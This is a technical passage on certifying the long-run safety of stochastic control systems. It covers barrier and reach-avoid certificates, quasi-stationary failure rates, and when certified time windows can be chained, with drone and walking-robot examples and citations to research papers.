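for every safe state x and every disturbance d in D, with a fixed a between 0 and 1. If v is nonnegative now, it is nonnegative at the next step too, so the states with v ≥ 0 form a robust invariant set.

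The second stage is a finite-horizon reach-avoid problem with that set as the target. It uses a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe set and grows by at least a factor g > 1 at each step until the system reaches the target. Since h is at most H outside the target, a system that starts with h ≥ b must arrive within K = ⌊log_g(H/b)⌋ + 1 steps. Requiring this growth under every disturbance in D is often too strict, so the method requires it only with probability at least 1 − η at each step. Checking this condition on sampled disturbances adds a confidence level to the guarantee. The system then reaches the invariant set safely with probability at least (1 − η)^K. This bound does not depend on how long the system operates afterwards, because the system runs no further risk once it is inside the set.

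In the main example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1. Each step halves the distance from the centre on average, but the noise gets stronger towards the edge. The largest robust invariant set is a smaller disc in the middle with 10% of the area, and a method that guards against every disturbance cannot certify any state outside it. With η = 0.03, the two-stage method certified 86.9% of the safe set. Its lower bound on the probability of staying safe for ever depends on how many steps a state needs to reach the smaller disc: 0.97 for one step, 0.86 for up to five and 0.63 for up to 15. A start at (0.45, 0) needs two steps, so its bound is 0.97² = 0.9409. An earlier finite-horizon method with the same η gives a bound of 0.97^N over N steps of operation, which is below 0.05 after 100 steps.

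These bounds can be extremely loose. The system moves outwards from (0.45, 0) only if the disturbance exceeds 0.83, which is nearly twelve standard deviations in the example's distribution. Its true chance of ever failing is far below one in a trillion, but the certified bound is 0.059. Most of that 0.059 comes from η, which Wu and colleagues chose in advance and could lower only by drawing more samples.

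The invariant set does not have to be the largest one. For a predator–prey model, a set covering 65.6% of the safe disc led to a certified region of 93.7%, and one covering 11.6% still led to 89.1%. However, a smaller set can take more steps to reach, which can weaken the bounds. For a drone, the invariant set might be a hovering region that the controller can hold in any wind up to 12 metres per second. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that the wind never exceeds that speed.

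### Noise that dies out at an equilibrium

A robust invariant set can be as small as a single point. The system from Chen and colleagues multiplies its state by a random factor, uniform between −1.5 and 0.5. The only robust invariant set in its safe set is the point 0, where the noise has no effect because any factor times zero is zero.

Certificates with c = 0 suit such systems well. With B(x) = x², the expected score falls at every step because the mean square of the factor is 0.583, and the bound on ever failing from −0.9 is 0.81. The steeper function B(x) = |x|⁵ also works, because the mean fifth power of the factor's absolute value is 0.95, and it lowers the bound to 0.59. The exact probability of failure within 50 steps is 0.2321, and further steps add very little, so even the better bound is more than twice the true value.

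The two-stage method would not help here, because the state approaches 0 but has zero probability of reaching it exactly, so there is no finite K. An unlimited guarantee requires an invariant set to exist, but the state does not have to reach it.

The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) notes that one set of infinite-horizon conditions requires, among other things, that the noise vanish at the equilibrium. Noise that scales with the state is reasonable for a population, where fewer animals means fewer random births and deaths. It is a poor model for a drone, because the wind doesn't drop when the drone reaches its hover point.

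### Counting only until arrival

A reach-avoid certificate can cover an unlimited horizon despite persistent noise because it applies only until the system reaches its target. A drone in Gaussian wind may have some chance of hitting a wall in every block of steps, but it can land before that happens.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use such certificates for systems in continuous time. They look for a smooth function V with four properties:

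- V ≥ 0 everywhere in the region studied.
- V ≤ 1 on the initial set.
- V ≥ β on the unsafe set.
- The expected value of V falls strictly at every safe state outside the target set.

The system then reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/β, with no time limit. Bounds of 0.95 and 0.99 therefore require β = 20 and β = 100, respectively. Dividing V by β gives a certificate B with c = 0 and starting value γ = 1/β.

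V must strictly decrease to force an arrival. If V only had to avoid rising, a drone that never moved would meet the condition. On a closed and bounded region, a strict decrease means V falls on average by at least some κ > 0 per second. V starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so the expected time until the system arrives or fails is at most 1/κ seconds. Publishing κ would therefore help in assessing exposure time as well as risk.

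Kong and colleagues trained neural controllers together with their certificates for four systems, each with a certified success probability of at least 0.95. The most realistic system was a model of the XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which has to move from near-hover to forward flight. Training took about 23 hours. All the simulated runs succeeded, so the certified risk of one in twenty per transition is probably well above the true risk in the model.

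Mazouz and colleagues obtain unlimited reach-avoid bounds from time-varying certificates whose allowances fall to zero after some finite step k. Their conditions give a lower bound on the probability of arriving within k + 1 steps, which also holds for an unlimited horizon because more time can't reduce that probability. Their unlimited bound of 0.98 for the aircraft model came from such a certificate with k = 10. The ordinary search over 20 steps gave a bound of only 0.82, although the true probability of arriving within 20 steps can't be lower than the probability within 11.

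Likewise, in the running example, if the drone reaches the pad safely within 100 steps with probability at least 0.99, then it does so at some time with probability at least 0.99. Its chance of hitting the wall before landing is at most 0.01, however long landing takes. The certificate, read as a reach-avoid probability, therefore already covers an unlimited horizon, but only until the drone lands.

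To guarantee safety alone over an unlimited horizon, a time-varying certificate would need allowances with a finite total. The total could be finite if the disturbances faded with time, but not if they continued unchanged.

### Claims of safety with probability one

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) claims a much stronger guarantee than a bound such as 0.99. It considers controllers that continuously adjust their command to keep a system safe under Gaussian noise, and states that two kinds of barrier function guarantee safety for all time with probability 1. Both start from a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. A zero control barrier function is h itself, whose expected rate of change must be at least −h. A reciprocal control barrier function behaves like 1/h, so it tends to infinity at the boundary.

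The claim is false for zero control barrier functions. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes it with a counterexample. Let x follow Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, with no control, and let the safe set be x ≥ 0, with h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −x whenever x is positive, so the condition holds. But x does not stay positive. With unit noise and a start at x = 1, it reaches zero within 1 second with probability 0.32 and within 100 seconds with probability 0.92.

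The error in Clark's proof was in an induction that followed h from one crossing of a chosen level to the next and showed that the claim held on each interval between crossings. But Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often in an instant, so all the crossing times in the proof coincide and the intervals never get past that instant. Five later works relied on the guarantee, according to So and colleagues.

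They could not repair this argument for reciprocal functions either, but they found a different proof that these functions do guarantee safety with probability 1. The guarantee requires the controller to push much harder near the boundary. Let μ be the average speed at which the controller pushes h away from zero, and σ the strength of the noise in h. With 1/h as the barrier function, μ has to grow at least about as fast as σ²/h near the boundary. For σ = 0.1 m per square root of a second, this means pushing the drone away from a wall at 1 m/s when it is 1 cm away, 10 m/s at 1 mm and 1,000 m/s at 0.01 mm.

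Unlimited control effort can guarantee safety over an unlimited horizon only if it grows fast enough near the boundary. So et al. consider μ = a · σ²/h^p, which becomes infinite at the boundary for any p above zero. If p is below 1 and the noise does not die out, the system still reaches the boundary with positive probability. If p is above 1, or if p = 1 and a is at least one half, it never does.

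No motor can deliver this because real thrust has a maximum, and a controller that updates every 0.1 s also holds its command fixed between updates while the noise continues. As in the table above, such a system has a fixed chance of leaving a bounded safe set at every step. A probability-one claim for a real neural controller therefore needs either bounded disturbances and a robust invariant set, or noise that vanishes where the system settles.

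### One charge per start

Let ε be a certified upper bound on the probability of ever failing after one start. Since ε does not depend on how long the system runs, its contribution to an hourly figure depends only on how often the system starts:

expected failures per hour ≤ ε × starts per hour.

This holds without any assumption that runs are independent, because expected numbers add up regardless. It does require every start to lie in the initial set. For ε = 0.01:

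| Use | Starts per hour | Expected failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One start every 30 days | 0.0014 | 0.000014 |
| One start per 8-hour shift | 0.125 | 0.00125 |
| One start every 10 seconds | 360 | 3.6 |

The same certificate gives hourly figures that differ by a factor of more than 250,000. Dividing 0.01 by ten seconds implicitly makes the assumption in the last row.

The figures are averages over many runs and do not apply to each hour of a run. In the 30-day case, the certificate allows the entire 0.01 to fall in the first minute, so the risk to somebody standing near the drone at take-off could be far higher than the average. The certificate also limits how long a given failure rate can last. If a system has a failure rate in the strict sense and its survival probability never drops below 0.99, the rate added up over all future time is at most −ln(0.99), or about 0.01005.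 A constant rate of 0.001 per second would reach that limit in about ten seconds. A system with a safety guarantee over an unlimited horizon therefore cannot have a constant failure rate above zero.

In a reach-avoid certificate, ε bounds the risk of one approach to the target. If a drone takes ten seconds to reach an inspection point and then hovers there for the rest of the hour, the certificate bounds the risk for those ten seconds and gives no bound for the other 59 minutes and 50 seconds. Kong and colleagues' certificates do not prove that the system stays in its target, so when they compared their method with an earlier one that does, they removed the checks for staying. If the target is a robust invariant set, as in the two-stage method of Wu and colleagues, the hovering adds no risk within the model and ε covers the whole hour. Otherwise the hovering needs its own certificate, and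 so does any new run that begins from the target. *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2026) addresses the probability that a system visits its target at least k times while remaining safe, which would suit a drone that has to return to the same point several times in one flight.

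## Does a system that survives 100 steps have a constant failure rate?

Suppose the drone keeps flying after step 100, and nobody lands it, repairs it or puts it back where it started. Let S(n) be the true probability that it is still safe after n steps. Its failure rate per step, conditional on survival, is

h(n) = 1 − S(n + 1)/S(n).

A certificate of 0.99 over 100 steps puts a lower limit on S(100) but no limit on h(n) afterwards. In many models h(n) settles to a constant, but this constant can be far from the 3.6 per hour that comes from dividing 0.01 by 10 seconds. h(n) may also reach it only after most drones have crashed.

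### One eigenvalue for the long run

If the safe set is divided into a finite number of states, the probabilities Q_ij of moving from safe state i to safe state j in one step form a matrix Q. Row i of Q adds up to 1 minus the probability of failing on the next step from i. The probability of surviving n steps from i is the sum of row i of Qⁿ.

For large n, Qⁿ depends mainly on the largest eigenvalue of Q, usually written λ, which here is a number between 0 and 1 and not a rate. This eigenvalue has a corresponding probability distribution α over the safe states that satisfies αQ = λα. If the drone's state has distribution α, the drone fails on the next step with probability 1 − λ, and if it does not fail, its state has distribution α again. The failure probability is therefore the same at every step, and the probability of surviving n steps is exactly λⁿ. Mathematicians call α a quasi-stationary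 distribution. It describes where the system tends to be, given that it has survived.

Other starts lead to the same rate in the end, under two conditions: the system can get from any safe state to any other without failing, and it does not move in a fixed cycle. Méléard and Villemonais (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, a survey that has animal populations in mind, prove that survival from state i then approaches

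S(n) ≈ C_i λⁿ.

The constant C_i depends on the starting state, but λ does not. C_i is above 1 for starting states that are safer than the average over α, and below 1 for more dangerous ones. With steps of Δt seconds, the long-run failure rate is −ln(λ)/Δt per second.

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a robot on a grid. The robot moves where its controller points with probability 0.6, stays put with probability 0.1, and moves to each of the other neighbouring cells with probability 0.1. The survival curves from three starting cells differ at first, but on a logarithmic scale all three end up with the same slope. *EigenSafe* also trains neural networks to estimate λ from recorded transitions, without a model of the physics, and uses λ as a single measure of how safe a controller is. Such an estimate proves nothing by itself, but an exponential certificate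 proves that λ is at least the certificate's decay factor, 1 − β.

### A drone that can degrade

A three-state chain shows how far a short window can mislead. The drone starts in a nominal state. At each step, a nominal drone degrades with probability 0.001, perhaps because a rotor loses some thrust, and a degraded drone crashes with probability 0.002. A degraded drone never recovers. The matrix Q has rows (0.999, 0.001) and (0, 0.998), and its eigenvalues are 0.999 and 0.998.

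The drone is still nominal after n steps with probability 0.999ⁿ. To find the probability that it is degraded but flying, add up the possible steps k at which it degraded:

Σ 0.999^(k−1) · 0.001 · 0.998^(n−k) = 0.999ⁿ − 0.998ⁿ, with k running from 1 to n.

Survival is the sum of the two:

S(n) = 2(0.999ⁿ) − 0.998ⁿ.

The drone survives 100 steps with probability 0.991, so a certificate of 0.99 over 100 steps would be true for it, with the nominal state as the initial set. Dividing the exact failure probability of 0.009 by 10 seconds gives about 3.2 failures per hour. The long-run rate is −ln(0.999)/0.1 s, or 36 per hour.

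| Time since start | Still flying | Share of survivors degraded | Failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 99.1% | 9% | 6.3 |
| 100 seconds | 60% | 39% | 28 |
| 5 minutes | 9.7% | 49% | 35 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5% | 50% | 36 |

The average of 3.2 is correct for the first ten seconds, and it would stay correct if somebody restored the drone to nominal after each window. Without that reset, degraded drones make up a growing share of the survivors and the failure rate climbs. A degraded drone fails at 72 per hour, but the overall rate levels off at 36 per hour because half the survivors are still nominal.

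Starting from the nominal state, the drone takes on average 1,000 steps to degrade and another 500 to crash. Its mean time to failure is therefore 150 seconds, and the reciprocal gives another failure rate, 24 per hour. An engineer could defend reporting 3.2, 24 or 36 per hour as "the failure rate" of this drone.

If the drone starts degraded, its probability of surviving n steps is 0.998ⁿ. Its failure rate is 72 per hour from the first step and never approaches 36, because a degraded drone cannot return to the nominal state. *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025) notes that chains with such one-way moves are not guaranteed to have a unique quasi-stationary distribution. This chain has two. One is split evenly between nominal and degraded, with λ = 0.999, and the other is all degraded, with λ = 0.998.

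One-way moves can also change the form of the survival law. If both probabilities were 0.001, survival from the nominal state would be 0.999ⁿ(1 + n/999), and the factor in brackets keeps growing with n. The failure rate would still tend to 36 per hour, but very slowly. It would be 31 per hour after ten minutes, when fewer than 2% of drones would still be flying. Champagnat and Villemonais (2022), in *Quasi-stationary distributions in reducible state spaces*, work out such polynomial corrections for general one-way chains.

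If the risk is concentrated at the start, a short window instead leads to an overestimate of the long-run rate. Suppose a drone crashes on its first step with probability 0.01 and on each later step with probability 10⁻⁸. Dividing the crash probability by the window length again gives 3.6 per hour, but the long-run rate is 0.00036 per hour.

### Forgetting the start before failing

The long-run rate is useful in practice only if the system forgets its start much faster than it fails. Let μ be the eigenvalue of Q that comes next after λ in size. Among surviving runs, the influence of the start fades roughly like (|μ|/λ)ⁿ. Saglam and Byl (2018), in *First Passage Value*, propose a "memory constant",

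(1 − λ)/(1 − |μ|),

which is roughly the time the system takes to forget divided by the time it takes to fail. Near 0, one rate describes almost the whole life of the system. For the drone that can degrade, the constant is 0.001/0.002 = 0.5, so most drones have crashed before the law sets in.

One of their examples is a traveller who moves at random between eight European cities until reaching Istanbul. The memory constant is 0.37, and the mean journey lasts between 1.3 and 10.7 days depending on the starting city, so the overall mean of 7.5 days describes most starts poorly. They then suppose that Paris has a billion inhabitants, which keeps the traveller there nearly all the time. The constant drops to about 0.0001, and the mean from most cities rises to close to 10,800 days. From Kiev it is only 2,121 days, because about four fifths of travellers who start there reach Istanbul almost at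 once. A start close to failure therefore needs separate treatment even when the memory constant is tiny.

Méléard and Villemonais consider a random walk that a catastrophe can end at any moment, and compare the catastrophe rate with the rate at which the effect of the starting state fades, which is 0.098 per unit of time. When the catastrophe rate is 0.001, nearly all runs survive long enough for the walk to come within 0.05 of its quasi-stationary distribution. At a rate of 0.098, only about 5% do, and at 0.5, fewer than one in a million do. Every state in this walk is equally dangerous, so the failure rate is constant from the start. Convergence to the quasi-stationary distribution affects the failure rate only when some safe states are more dangerous than others, as in almost any real machine.

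Eigenvalues are hard to compute for systems with many state variables. Champagnat and Villemonais (2014), in *Exponential convergence to quasi-stationary distribution and Q-process*, give two conditions that do not mention them:

- After some fixed time t₀, the survivors from every start have a common component: a distribution ν that makes up at least a fraction c₁ of each group.
- The chance of surviving for any further time from ν is at least c₂ times the chance from the best start.

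Together, the two conditions ensure that the distance to a unique quasi-stationary distribution shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − c₁c₂ over each interval of length t₀. They are also necessary for exponential convergence at a uniform speed from all starts. The drone that can degrade meets the first condition because some survivors from either start are degraded. It fails the second because 0.998ⁿ becomes negligible compared with 2(0.999ⁿ) as n grows.

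### Walking machines on rough ground

Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, applied the eigenvalue method to simple models of walking, with one footfall as the unit of time. On rough ground these machines are certain to fall eventually, but they may walk for a very long time first. The study measures this by the mean first-passage time, the average number of steps before a fall. From state i it satisfies

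m_i = 1 + Σ_j Q_ij m_j,

since the machine takes one step and then, if it has not fallen, faces the mean time of its new state. Averaged over the quasi-stationary distribution, the mean is 1/(1 − λ).

Byl and Tedrake's first model is the rimless wheel, which has a mean life of 643,600 impacts. Steinhardt and Tedrake used that figure to judge their certificate. The wheel has eight spokes and rolls down a slope that averages 8 degrees and varies at random from step to step with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. Byl and Tedrake divided its speed into 250 values and obtained λ = 0.999998446. The next eigenvalue is about 0.5, so the influence of the starting speed roughly halves at every impact, and the memory constant is about three in a million. The mean time therefore hardly depends on the starting speed. It lies between 641,000 and 644,000 impacts for all the starting speeds they plot,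 so one number is enough to describe every start.

A system with a long mean life can still fail early. Saglam and Byl point out that when λ is close to 1, only about 37% of runs last longer than the mean. One wheel in a hundred stops within about 6,500 impacts.

The second model, the compass gait walker, has two rigid legs joined at the hip and walks down a 4-degree slope. When the slope varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the walker's mean time to a fall is about 180,000 steps. (For 1 degree the paper gives 390 steps in one place and about 20 in another, so doubling the standard deviation shortens the mean time by a factor of at least 400.) Unlike the wheel, this walker is highly sensitive to its starting state. A large region of starting states has nearly the same mean time, and it closely resembles the region from which the walker would never fall on a perfectly even slope.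 A walker that starts outside the region on an even slope falls within about four steps. The single mean time therefore applies to most useful starting states, but somebody has to check that the machine starts in one of them.

The controller can change λ by a factor of more than 100. Byl and Tedrake gave the compass gait walker a motor at the hip and a push-off at each step, and let the height of the ground vary by about 1 cm per step. The walker averaged 76 steps before falling when its controller used only the statistics of the terrain, and 12,000 when the controller also used the height of the next step.

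*Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (Talele and Byl, 2019) applies the same method to controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning. The simulated robot has a torso, two hips and two knees. In each gait cycle, its torso received a brief 1,000-newton push with probability 0.6. A controller trained without pushes fell after about 32 steps on average, while one trained with pushes lasted about 10,467.

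Their results also show that the long-run rate depends strongly on the assumed disturbances. In one test, the robot had a 40% chance of a 600-newton push per cycle. It never fell when the pushes were all forward or all backward, but with a mixture of both at the same total probability, it fell after 32,260 steps on average. In another test, pushes of many kinds came in only 2% of gait cycles. The mean time to a fall was 958,000 cycles when no pushes came in the first 0.1 seconds of a cycle, and about 4,900 when some did. At roughly half a second per cycle, those times are about 130 hours and 41 minutes.

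These are numerical estimates, not proven bounds. Both studies replace a continuous state with a mesh of points, and Byl and Tedrake note that interpolating between the points adds a little noise. Their method also stops working for very safe machines, because once the mean time to failure exceeds about 10¹⁴ steps, the difference between λ and 1 is too small for their software to resolve.

### Exit rates in continuous time

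The same law holds for diffusions, systems that random noise pushes continuously. Let T be the time at which the system leaves the safe set. Its exit rate is the limit of −ln P(T > t)/t as t grows. *A variational characterization of the optimal exit rate for controlled diffusions* (Arapostathis and Borkar, 2020) covers bounded safe sets with smooth boundaries and noise that acts in every direction. In this setting, if a controller reacts only to the current state, the exit rate equals the principal eigenvalue of the closed loop's differential operator with zero boundary values. The lowest achievable exit rate does not depend on the starting state. A controller that reacts only to the current state can achieve it, so using past states as well cannot lower the rate further.

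*Quasistationary Distributions and Ergodic Control Problems* (Budhiraja, Dupuis and colleagues, 2021) gives the constant as well for an uncontrolled diffusion. If r is the exit rate, e^(rt) · P(T > t) tends to a positive function of the starting state, which corresponds to C_i.

In one dimension we can calculate everything by hand. Let a drone with no position control drift at random between two walls 2 m apart, with noise of 0.1 m per square root of a second. The operator is half the squared noise strength times the second derivative, and its principal eigenfunction is cos(πx/2), where x is the distance in metres from the midpoint. The exit rate is therefore

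π² · 0.1²/8 = 0.0123 per second, or 44 per hour.

A drone that starts midway between the walls has a 0.0031 chance of hitting one in the first 10 seconds. Dividing this by the window gives 1.1 failures per hour, which is 40 times lower than the long-run rate. The failure rate rises because the drone needs time to drift to a wall, even though the drone itself does not degrade. The constant is (4/π) · cos(πx/2), so it is 1.27 for a start in the middle and 0.20 for a start 10 cm from a wall, but drones that survive long enough from either start go on to fail at 44 per hour. An initial set well inside the safe set is a natural choice for a strong certificate, but a short window will then often underestimate the long-run rate.

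### Systems with no constant rate

All these results assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step and that the state contains everything relevant to the risk. Fuel, wear and weather can each invalidate the results in different ways.

A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes runs out of power by step 12,000. If the state includes the charge, which falls by one unit at every step, the drone is never in the same state twice. Then Q¹²⁰⁰⁰ and λ are both zero, and no law of the form Cλⁿ applies. The drone may satisfy a certificate of 0.99 over its first 100 steps and still be certain to come down within an hour.

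With wear, the failure rate can rise without limit. If the probability of failing on step n is 2n in a million, survival over 100 steps is again about 0.99, but after one minute the rate is 43 per hour and still rising. In models with a limited number of damage levels, the rate levels off instead. *Quasistationary distributions for one-dimensional diffusions with killing* describes one model of ageing that was meant to reproduce death rates that rise exponentially with age, but turned out to level off at a constant rate. The rate levels off even though individuals keep ageing because, as with the drone that can degrade, a steady share of the survivors is in better condition. A machine's failure rate may not level off until well after its owner would have scrapped it.

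Weather changes Q. If the wind picks up during the afternoon, survival depends on a product of different matrices, and no single eigenvalue describes it. If calm and storm alternate at random with fixed probabilities, adding the weather to the state makes the failure rate settle to a constant again. But the effect of the starting conditions then fades no faster than the weather changes, which may take hours, so a drone that took off in calm air may have a misleadingly low failure rate for most of its flight.

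Repeating ground is a milder case, because the failure rate per lap can be constant in the long run even though the rate per step is not. An average over whole laps is therefore meaningful, but a figure from part of a lap may not be. Byl and Tedrake also tested their motorised walker on ground that repeats every 7 metres, as it does for a laboratory robot that walks in circles on a boom. They found several eigenvalues of nearly the same size just below 1, most of them complex, and the distribution of surviving walkers cycled instead of settling. *Quasi-stationarity and quasi-ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains with absorbing boundaries moving periodically* (2017) studies a related case, in which the boundary of the unsafe set moves periodically.

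## When can certified windows be joined end to end?

We can join any number of windows if every new window starts inside the initial set X0, which is called the reset condition, although the guarantee weakens with each added window. For example, the drone that can degrade keeps its low initial failure rate only if somebody restores it to its nominal state after every window.

### The chaining result

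A window counts as a success only if the system stays safe for all N steps and is inside X0 at step N. If a window succeeds with probability at least 1 − p from every state in X0, then n windows in a row all succeed with probability at least (1 − p)^n.

The proof adds one window at a time. Let A_n be the event that the first n windows all succeed, and let 1_{A_n} equal 1 if it occurs and 0 if not. For n = 1 the claim is the assumption itself. If A_n occurs, the next window starts from some state in X0, and its disturbances are fresh draws from the modelled distribution. Whatever happened earlier, that window succeeds with probability at least 1 − p. Averaging over all possible pasts gives

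P(A_{n+1}) = E[1_{A_n} · P(window n + 1 succeeds | the past)] ≥ (1 − p) · P(A_n),

and repeating this step gives (1 − p)^n.

The proof replaces the past with the current state, which is valid if the system has the Markov property. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives a general form of this property, in which the expected value of any bounded quantity that depends on the future, given the past, is the same as for a system started from the current state.

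If the drone's 0.01 failure bound covered both hitting a wall and missing X0 at step 100, the drone would complete an hour of 360 windows without failure with probability at least 0.99^360, or about 0.027. The 3.6 failures per hour from plain division would also be a valid upper bound on the failure frequency, provided someone put the drone back in X0 immediately after each failure.

### Windows need not be independent

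Only as an exact survival probability does 0.99^360 require independent windows. As a lower bound it doesn't. Suppose that X0 has a sheltered end, from which a window fails with probability 0.001, and an exposed end, from which it fails with probability 0.01. A drone always returns to the end where it started, and a coin toss decides which end that is. The outcomes are clearly dependent, since a drone that has survived many windows is probably at the sheltered end. The true probability of surviving the hour is

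(0.999^360 + 0.99^360)/2 = 0.36.

Treating the windows as independent, each with the average survival probability of 0.9945, would give 0.14. The chaining result gives 0.027, a valid but very loose bound.

The result needs a bound that holds for every state in X0, not just on average. Suppose a window fails with probability 0.1 from one tenth of X0 and never fails from the rest. If starts are spread evenly over X0, the average failure probability is 0.01. But if the controller tends to bring the drone back to the dangerous tenth, later windows fail with probability close to 0.1, which is about 36 failures per hour instead of 3.6. Tests from random starts could easily miss this higher rate.

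The other requirement is that new disturbances follow the modelled distribution regardless of what happened before. A gale that lasts from one window into the next violates this requirement unless the state includes the wind. Similarly, Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, add unknown but fixed parameters to the state so that one certificate covers every value in a given range. The state should also include the controller's memory. If the controller keeps a running average of past errors, a drone in the right position may still be outside X0 because its average is wrong.

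### Where is the drone at step 100?

A safety certificate covers the path up to step N but does not restrict where in the safe set the path ends. With N = 100, a drone that is intact at step 100 but 1 cm from a wall and moving towards it counts as a success, even though the next window would start from a very dangerous state.

Suppose the chance of hitting a wall within a window is at most 0.01, and the chance of ending safe but outside X0 is at most 0.03. The two outcomes cannot both happen, so their probabilities add, and the p in the chaining result is 0.04. The hourly figure rises from 3.6 to 360 × 0.04 = 14.4. The guaranteed probability of getting through the hour drops from 0.027 to 0.96^360, about 0.0000004.

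Three quarters of the 14.4 comes from windows that end safely, but in states from which nobody has proved a bound on failure. These windows need not lead to crashes, but without a bound the calculation has to count them as failures.

For the drone that can degrade, this accounting explains the whole difference between the short-run and long-run rates. The initial set is the nominal state, and in one window the drone crashes with probability 0.009 and ends degraded but flying with probability 0.086, so p is 0.095. The probability of success is exactly 0.999^100, and joining windows gives a survival bound that decays at 36 per hour, the same as the drone's true long-run rate. Counting only the 0.009 would underestimate that rate by a factor of about ten.

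### Restarting the certificate at every step

If the drone is in a safe state x_k at step k, the linear bound applies from there, and the probability of failing within the next N steps is at most B(x_k) + cN. Restarting the certificate at step k therefore guarantees a 0.99 probability of avoiding failure for the next ten seconds only if B(x_k) + cN is at most 0.01 over that window. A state can be safe and still have a B(x_k) too large to meet this condition.

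The trouble is that B(x_k) replaces γ. The drone started with a score of at most γ, but its score may have risen since, and close to a wall it is near 1. All the certificate limits is the average, which is at most γ + ck after k steps if we freeze the paths that have failed. The restarted bound is then, on average, at most

γ + ck + cN = γ + c(k + N),

which is the original bound for k + N steps. Restarting has gained nothing. To keep γ at every restart, the drone would have to be in X0 at every step, and from the edge of X0 a single gust may carry it out with probability one half.

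The linear bound can't prove the reset condition at the end of a window either. Suppose X0 consists of all safe states with a score of at most γ. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the nonnegative score ends the window above γ is at most its mean divided by γ. This gives a bound of (γ + cN)/γ, which is never below 1.

A certificate that pulls the score down can do better. Take the condition from Santoyo and colleagues, in which the expected next score is at most B(x)/α + β, with α above 1. Among paths that stay safe, Markov's inequality then limits the probability of ending with a score above γ to

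α^(−N) + (1 − α^(−N)) · αβ/((α − 1)γ).

With N = 100, γ = 0.0096, α = 1.04 and β = 0.0000037, this is 0.03, and the bound on failure within the window is 0.01. These are the two figures in the drone example, so one certificate can supply both.

But with this certificate, it is better to use one long window than to join short ones. Its conditions do not depend on N, so the exponential formula can be applied over 36,000 steps from a single start, which bounds the probability of failing within the hour at 0.13. Joining 360 windows gives 14.4 per hour for the same system because it adds γ and the risk of missing X0 every ten seconds. Joining is mainly useful when one long window is unavailable, as with time-varying certificates that are valid only up to their own horizon, or when the task changes along the way.

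### A target inside the next initial set

A reach-avoid certificate gives some information about where the system ends up, since success means arriving in the target set. If one window's target set lies inside the next window's initial set, the reset condition holds whenever a window succeeds. The remaining 0.01 of probability already includes late arrivals, so missing X0 doesn't need a separate term.

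The target set of one window must lie inside the initial set X0 of the next, taking every state variable into account. A landing zone defined only by position is not inside an X0 that also limits speed to half a metre per second. A certificate whose initial set excludes its own target, as Xue and Ong require, cannot be used for two windows in a row. A drone shuttling between two pads would need one certificate for the outbound flight and another for the return, each with a target inside the other's initial set.

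Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, build this matching into the design of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Each controller has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. The controllers are composable if every exit set lies entirely inside each entry set that it overlaps. A simple model of the whole task then treats each controller as one move, which either succeeds with probability p_c or leads to a permanent failure state. They prove that if each controller achieves its p_c from every entry state, the real system completes the task with at least the probability calculated from this model. In their experiments, they estimate each p_c from repeated runs, so the inputs to the theorem are not certified.

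*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that produces certified inputs. The algorithm turns a task into a graph without loops, in which each node is a region of states and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to another. For each edge, it trains a neural controller and a certificate, and searches for the highest probability that it can prove. It then multiplies these bounds along the best route. The proof is the same induction as above, with a different p for each window and disturbances drawn independently at every step.

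They tested it on a square floor plan of nine rooms with walls between some of them. An agent moves about 0.1 room widths per step, with random noise, and has to get from the first room to the one diagonally opposite. A single controller trained for the whole journey occasionally hit a wall, and the method could prove no bound for it. With the journey split up and a limit of four hours per subtask, the algorithm certified nine edges, with bounds from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best route has three edges:

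0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 = 0.33.

The certified probability of completing the journey is therefore 33%, whereas the direct method had proved nothing. The guarantee is still weak, and probably very loose, since none of the plotted runs of the three joined controllers entered a wall.

Splitting the journey further would have lowered its overall bound. The middle edge, at 61.5%, skips a room. The same results table includes a detour between the same two rooms, made up of three shorter edges at 72.2%, 73.3% and 68.5%. Each is higher than 61.5%, but every added edge multiplies the bound by another factor below one. The product of the three is only 36%, which would lower the bound for the whole journey to about 20%.

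Because losses multiply across edges, a small improvement in each edge's bound matters a great deal. The 2022 paper by the same group had a bound of 1 − 1/L, where the certificate starts at no more than 1 and is at least L on the unsafe set. Žikelić and colleagues improve this to 1 − r^m/L, because the certificate's value needs at least m steps to climb from 1 to L and its expected value shrinks by a factor of r at each step. For L = 100, r = 0.99 and m = 200, as in their comparison, the bound rises from 0.99 to 0.99866. Over 360 joined windows, the bound rises from 0.99^360 = 0.027 to 0.99866^360 = 0.62, and the hourly figure drops from 3.6 to 0.48.

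In both methods, the next controller takes over as soon as the system reaches its target, so the windows vary in length and the figure of 360 windows per hour can no longer be derived from the horizon.

### Physical resets and run-time checks

People or machinery can also reset the system. A docking cradle that holds the drone in a fixed position before each flight meets the reset condition without any proof about where the last flight ended. The cradle's own errors add to p, so if it seats the drone wrongly once in 1,000 times, p rises from 0.01 to 0.011. The reset must also restore everything that the state includes, and a cradle that repositions a degraded drone does not repair its weak rotor. A handover to another controller restores nothing, so that controller's initial set must contain every state in which the handover can happen.

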